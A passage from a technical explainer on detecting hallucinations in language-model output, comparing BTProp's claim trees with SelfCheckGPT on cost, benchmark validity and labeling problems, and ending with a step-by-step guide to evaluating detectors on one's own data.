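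The biographies in Wikibio-GPT3 have eight sentences on average, so at this rate BTProp would make 176 calls for one biography. SelfCheckGPT would make nearly the same number, 180, with 20 calls to write the samples and 8 × 20 = 160 to compare each sentence with each sample. Asking the model for its confidence in each sentence would take only eight calls.

The calls differ, however. SelfCheckGPT writes 20 full biographies, but its comparisons produce one word each, and it can run all the calls in two rounds. BTProp must finish splitting a sentence before choosing a strategy, and it must have an answer before rewriting a claim. Correcting the year takes six successive rounds. This may be why Hou and colleagues found BTProp slower and named time as its main limitation. They also varied the number of samples and found that SelfCheckGPT's gains leveled off, so giving it more time didn't close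 the gap with BTProp. They timed Llama 3 8B according to the preprint but GPT-3.5 according to the published version, so the times are best treated as rough.

SelfCheckGPT works nearly as well with far fewer samples. When Manakul and colleagues used 4 samples instead of 20, the correlation between its scores for whole biographies and human ratings fell only from 0.783 to 0.765. For eight sentences, the 4-sample version needs 36 calls, about a fifth as many as BTProp, which makes it a fairer comparison for anyone with a limited budget.

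The computation needed rises quickly with tree depth. If every claim gets three premises, a tree has 12 claims below the root at depth two, 39 at depth three and 120 at depth four. BTProp's trees grow more slowly because it never expands corrections, but each layer of premises still multiplies the work. Hou and colleagues limit the depth to two and suggest expanding only selected claims in future.

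If a detector skipped every sentence in which the model is confident, it would miss errors that the trees are meant to catch. In BTProp's emission table, 32% of false sentences scored 0.9 or more, and they would never get a tree. A first pass with four SelfCheckGPT samples might be a better way to choose which sentences get one. Prices have also fallen enough that some users may not need to choose at all. King and colleagues, for instance, built and scored a whole Confidence Reasoning Graph for $0.04 to $0.07.

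### Newer models and newer tests

There appears to be no test of BTProp on a model from 2025 or 2026. Other recent tree systems have mostly tackled related tasks, such as verifying people's claims or judging the work of AI agents. Oomen and colleagues tested for hallucinations, but their tree checks summaries against a source. So nobody seems to have shown whether a tree scored from a current model's own confidence still detects hallucinations better than that confidence alone.

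The closest test, in *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025), uses a different kind of hierarchy to check long answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The method splits an answer into atomic claims, samples more answers and links each sampled answer to the claims it entails. It then arranges claims and answers in nested groups, choosing the grouping that describes the links most compactly. Claims that many answers support sit in dense groups and get low uncertainty scores, while claims with few links get high scores. The branches of the resulting tree show which claims and answers belong together, but not premises, corrections or contradictions. The method is closer to SelfCheckGPT than to BTProp. Zhao and colleagues report better results than earlier detectors across 24 combinations of model and dataset, most of them with short answers.

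Some new detectors are tested on old answers. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) ran some of its main tests on the ChatGPT answers released with FELM in 2023. Old answers have reliable human labels, which take a lot of work to replace. FactCheckGPT's annotators spent 15 to 30 minutes on a short answer, even with software to help. But the errors in old answers may be easier to spot than a current model's. They are also probably more common, which affects how useful a detector is.

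Suppose a detector catches 70% of false statements and wrongly flags 20% of true ones. If 73% of statements are false, as in Wikibio-GPT3, about 90% of the detector's warnings are correct. If 15% are false, as in FELM-Science, 38% of its warnings are correct. If a newer model gets 3% of its statements wrong, about 10% of the warnings are correct, even though the detector's AUROC is the same in all three cases.

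SelfCheckGPT's results vary widely between tests. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that covers many kinds of generated text, its NLI version scored from 53 to 92. In *BEACON* (2026), approximate versions of it had an AUROC of only about 0.58, while a classifier trained on 31 signals reached 0.81. This comparison favors the classifier, because the baselines were untrained raw scores. One baseline, cluster entropy, had an AUROC of 0.28, which is far enough below 0.5 to be useful if reversed. Flagging answers with low cluster entropy instead of high would have given 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, better than any other baseline, though *BEACON* presents the 0.28 as evidence that single signals are too weak.

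### Labels that measure something else

A detector can look bad because the labels don't measure what it detects. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in question answering. Many question-answering benchmarks have a short reference answer for each question, and a program labels the model's answer by comparing it with the reference.

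Suppose a model is asked when Marie Curie moved to Paris, and the reference answer is "1891". The model answers that she moved in 1891 and enrolled at the Sorbonne. Both facts are true, but the reference doesn't mention the Sorbonne. The answer is therefore a hallucination if the labels are based on faithfulness to the reference, but not if they are based on factual correctness.

Valjakka and colleagues had one annotator label 900 answers by three small models for factual correctness and a second label 300 of them. The two annotators' agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Several automatic labelers then judged the same answers. The language models among these labelers used different prompts, one for judging faithfulness to the reference and another for judging factual correctness.

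The table covers the 300 answers written by Mistral 7B. The human annotator judged 147 of them correct and 153 hallucinated. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share. The last column gives the AUROC, calculated from the error counts, that a detector would get if its verdicts matched every human label.

| Source of the labels | Correct answers marked as hallucinations | Hallucinations marked as correct | AUROC of a perfect detector |
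|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 24 | 20 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 28 | 18 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 40 | 17 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 144 | 0 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE-L overlap with the reference | 12 | 81 | 0.74 |
| NLI model, strict entailment by the reference | 138 | 2 | 0.67 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 marked all but three of the correct answers as hallucinations. A perfect detector of false answers would seem to miss nearly half of these "hallucinations", and its AUROC would be lower than BTProp's on FELM-Science. The prompt affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less, so a stronger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a separate check, Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from answers and judged them again with the faithfulness prompt. The share of correct answers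 marked as hallucinations fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests the additions caused much of the error.

BTProp's benchmarks avoid this problem because people labeled them for errors of fact, but their definitions still affect the results. Manakul and colleagues tried a narrower definition on their biographies, counting only entirely made-up sentences as false and leaving out articles that were pure invention. SelfCheckGPT's AUC-PR dropped from 93.4 to 53.2. Some of that drop occurred because false sentences were rarer, which lowered the score for random guessing from 73.0 to 29.7, but mixed articles are also harder to check.

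FELM has an error category for irrelevant content. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the question asks for a country where most people love playing rugby, and the model replies that New Zealand considers rugby a national passion. They label this reply an error, but BTProp judges only truth, so it should accept it. The labels are also uncertain on truth. Two annotators agreed on 87.7% of the science segments, so they disagreed on about 84 of the 683, nearly as many as the 101 finally labeled false. These labeling problems make a gain of a point or two in AUROC hard to interpret.

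### A test on one's own data

Anyone thinking of using a claim tree can run a better-matched test on a few hundred answers:

1. Write down what counts as a false statement before looking at any scores. The rule should cover partly wrong sentences, irrelevant ones, statements that nobody can verify and empty ones such as "Sure!".
2. Collect answers from the model that will be in use, to a random sample of real questions. Choosing answers that look wrong, as FactCheckGPT did, saves labeling time but exaggerates how often errors occur. With 200 false statements and 800 true ones, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.8 is about 2 points.
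3. Have people label the statements with access to a search engine, and have a second person label at least a third of them independently. If a language model does most of the labeling, its prompt should say that a detail missing from the reference is an error only if it is false. Check its labels against a human-labeled sample first.
4. Put half of the answers aside for the final test. Use the other half to set the emission table and the threshold. Divide the data by whole answers, because sentences from the same answer often share an error.
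5. Run BTProp against the model's plain confidence, SelfCheckGPT with 4 and with 20 samples, and a stronger model that simply answers whether the statement is true. Include a program that flags everything. If any detector has an AUROC well below 0.5, check whether its scores run in the wrong direction.
6. Report AUROC, AUC-PR and the share of false statements, as well as precision and recall at the threshold chosen in step 4. If users will see the probabilities, measure calibration too.
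7. To see whether a lead could be chance, draw a new test set of the same size from the test answers, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between the two detectors. Do this a thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, the test hasn't shown which detector is better.
8. Save every tree, and read the ones that missed an error or raised a false alarm. Sort the failures by whether the split, a link, a score or the label was at fault. Also sample each false answer several times and count how many errors never change, since more samples won't catch those.
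9. Record the calls, the cost and the waiting time for each method. If BTProp finds 12 more false statements than four-sample SelfCheckGPT at the same precision and costs $6 more, each extra error costs 50 cents to find. That is cheap for medical advice and probably too much for a casual chat.
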